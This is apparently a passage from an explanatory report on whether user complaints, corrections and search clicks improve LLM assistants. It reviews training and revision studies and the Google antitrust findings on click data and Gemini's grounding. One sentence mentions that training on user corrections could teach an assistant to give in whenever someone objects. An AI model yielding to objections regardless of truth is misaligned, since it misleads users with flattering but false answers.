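To see whether complaints could improve a model, Liu and colleagues collected answers that had drawn one and had GPT-4o mini write replacements. One set of replacements used only the original question, while the other also used the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat:

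| Replacement answers based on | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The question, old answer and complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved the models' answers to the short questions but worsened their answers to the longer ones. Training on LMSYS conversations also lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaints taught the models to guess unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request is already clear. In one of their examples of feedback, the user requests an improvement without pointing out anything false: "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

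A simpler method, which encourages replies that users praised and discourages those they complained about, did no better. It left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

Wang and colleagues got better results from complaints. Their method, DRIFT, uses a reply that dissatisfied a user as the bad example. For the good example, the model writes a better reply based on the whole conversation, including the complaint. The model then trains on the pair and writes new good examples for the next round. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and one with 14 billion from 55.1 to 58.4.

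For comparison, the researchers tried a method whose good examples were replies that had satisfied users. The smaller model's score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. Models may therefore learn more from complaints than from thanks, but the methods also differed in where their good examples came from. The satisfying replies came from older ChatGPT models, while DRIFT's good examples came from the model in training.

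None of these training experiments directly measured whether the models' answers became more accurate. In DRIFT, nobody checked whether the new reply was better than the old one. If the model had learned the story about fish and the user had complained only that the answer was too long, both replies would probably repeat the story. Training would then reward the shorter reply without correcting the error.

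### Repairing answers with known errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, come closer to measuring correctness, because they planted the errors themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mainly in mathematics and programming, and had another model write four versions of each answer, each with a different mistake, for a total of 2,000 faulty answers. One mistake changed a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database into one that deletes every account.

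Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers with and without feedback. A stronger model, which had been told how to fix each mistake, judged whether the new answer fixed it. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The table shows how often the mistake was fixed.

| Feedback given | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
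| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This is good evidence that words help more than a rating alone. Being told only that its answer was wrong, as with a thumbs-down, helped Gemini about a third as much as a full correction. But Gemini also corrected most of the mistakes with no feedback, so a capable model may gain less from its users than a weak one.

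These simulated users were also ideal, because the model that planted each mistake also wrote the feedback. Feedback always came and was meant to be right, so in the notation above, n was 1 and m was 0. The experiment shows what a model can do with good corrections, but not how many good corrections it would get from real people.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. With feedback, Gemini resolved 89% of them instead of 70%, and Qwen resolved 53% instead of 26%. Here the judge model assessed only whether the new answer did what the user had asked, so an answer that followed a mistaken user would count as a success. The judge's verdicts also agreed poorly with a human check.

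Before this test, the researchers filtered out complaints that applied only to one person, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, and kept 48% of the feedback. A company that trained on the discarded feedback would teach everyone's assistant the wishes of individual users.

### Why AI judges miss corrections

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked an AI judge which of two revised answers was better, without telling it what the mistake had been. They looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the mistake, so the judge should have chosen that answer every time.

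| | Gemini 3 Flash's answers | Qwen3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | 34% | 54% |

The percentages are how often the judge chose the answer that had fixed the problem, rather than choosing the other answer or calling a tie. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did best on Qwen's answers with planted mistakes, probably because mistakes that are too hard for a small model are often easy for a large one to see. It did much worse on mistakes that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't repair alone. The figures for real complaints are less reliable because they depend on the weaker check of whether the problem was fixed.

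These results help explain the mixed findings of Liu and colleagues, who also relied on AI judges. They used a reward model to compare the two kinds of replacement answer for LMSYS. The answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but 19% of the time when it was given only the original question, so some real improvements may have gone unrewarded.

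The judge may not account for all of the difference. Liu and colleagues compared complaints with a fresh answer from a stronger model, which might never have made the original mistake, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise a faulty answer. More importantly, a correction that fixes one answer may not be a good training example. Telling an assistant about rocks may fix its answer about the ocean, but training on many such exchanges could teach it to give in whenever someone objects.

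Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to help in training too, but they tested only revisions of single answers. To find out whether it does, someone would need to train a model on real corrections and test it on new questions with known answers.

### Finding the step that failed

Even a justified complaint may not show a company what to fix. Dai and colleagues describe how an assistant that searches the web splits a complex question into smaller ones, retrieves passages for each, and writes an answer from them. If someone asks why the ocean is salty and whether it is getting saltier, a bad answer could come from any of the three steps.

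| Step | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Splitting the question | The assistant searches only for why the ocean is salty |
| Retrieval | It finds the hobbyist's page about fish |
| Writing | It finds the geology department's page but misreads it |

A thumbs-down applies to the whole process that produced an answer. Suppose that process has three steps, and each causes a third of the bad answers. If the company adjusts all three after every complaint, two thirds of its adjustments will be to steps that had worked. A search engine avoids this problem because each click is on a single document.

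A written correction can narrow down the cause of an error. If a user writes that the salt comes from rocks, the company can check the passages the assistant retrieved. If fish appear in those passages, retrieval probably failed, and if only rocks appear, the model probably made the mistake while writing. The company could automate this check for many answers, but it would still have to find out whether the user was right.

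Dai and colleagues propose asking users for feedback at every step. In their "User Debug Mode", people could edit the smaller questions, rate the retrieved documents and rewrite parts of the answer. In "Shadow User Mode", a software agent would learn a person's preferences and give feedback on their behalf. The system could use this feedback to improve the current answer and later to retrain each component. A "feedback store" would let people share their corrections and perhaps earn money from them.

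This perspective paper proposes a design without testing it. Rating documents separately would solve much of the tracing problem, but few people are likely to do it, since hardly anyone opens an answer's sources. A simulated user would supply far more feedback. But if it learned from someone who liked the hobbyist's page, it would probably rate the page highly too, so its feedback would be no better evidence of truth than that person's.

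### The search engine inside an assistant

Clicks from ordinary searches can help with one of the three steps, because an assistant that retrieves web pages needs a way to rank them. The *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* describes how this works in Google's products.

Google keeps a large log, called Glue, of what people do on its results pages. It includes the text of each query, the person's location and type of device, the results they saw, what they clicked or hovered over, and how long they stayed. One part of it, Navboost, collects the queries and clicks for ordinary web results. Navboost uses 13 months of data, an amount Bing would take more than 17 years to receive.

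Google also trains a ranking model called RankEmbed on a sample of search logs and on scores from paid human raters. It uses a hundredth as much data as earlier ranking models but produces better results, especially for unusual queries. So the quality of results depends on more than the amount of click data.

RankEmbed connects these clicks to Google's assistant, Gemini. Gemini uses a system named FastSearch to base its answers on web pages, which engineers call grounding. FastSearch ranks pages with signals from RankEmbed and returns a short list for the model to read. It is faster than Google's full search engine because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are worse.

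Someone who has never used Gemini can therefore influence its answers by clicking on search results. If searchers favour the hobbyist's page, FastSearch may give Gemini that page more often, and Gemini may repeat the story about fish. A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. However, human raters may push the hobbyist's page back down, and Gemini's training may keep it from repeating the error.

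Overall, the court found that grounding makes answers more factual and reduces the number of claims that models invent. Clicks contribute to this accuracy by helping the ranker find pages on the right subject, although they are poor at separating true pages from false ones on the same subject.

Clicks contribute much less to the language model itself. Google considered using click data in the first stage of training Gemini, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies don't use it at that stage either. Google does use "search data" to fine-tune the model behind its AI summaries, but the plaintiffs didn't establish what the data was or how much it mattered.

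The court also found that Gemini had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factuality. If clicks made an assistant much more accurate, Google's enormous click log should have given Gemini a lead. This evidence is only indirect, since the companies' models differ in many other ways, and the comparison dates from 2025.

Search engines may also receive fewer new clicks as people take more of their questions to assistants. When a model reads the search results for someone, the engine receives a query, but no person chooses among the pages.

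### Whether AI companies can get Google's data

The court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with "Qualified Competitors", which the plaintiffs must certify. Google must provide the data at least twice, but it doesn't have to share its ranking models, their signals, the human raters' scores or Gemini's training data. The court described ChatGPT and Perplexity as emerging competitors in search, which suggests that AI companies could qualify if they build their own search technology.

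OpenAI has a clear use for better search data. It asked Google for a partnership to ground ChatGPT's answers, but Google declined. OpenAI then decided to build its own search index because of problems with the quality of other suppliers' results.

The American order may still change on appeal, and if Google wins, it may not have to share the data in the United States. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google had monopolised search and to reverse a decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with companies such as Apple. In October, Google was asking the same court to overturn the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search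 Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December.

The European Union's rules include AI companies more explicitly. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to start sharing anonymised ranking, query, click and view data in January 2027, according to *Europe requires Google to share data* (Davison, 2026). *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that chatbots with a search function can be eligible, as can rival search engines. Eligible companies will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026).

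Google objects that the European order will expose people's private searches to unfamiliar companies (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies*, 2026). The risk is greatest for rare queries. Someone in a small town who searches for an unusual disease may be identifiable even if the search data omits their name.

But rare queries are also the ones smaller companies most need data on. Google's privacy filters removed 99% of queries from an earlier European release, according to testimony in the American case. With more rare queries, a rival's assistant could get better at finding pages about an uncommon disease.
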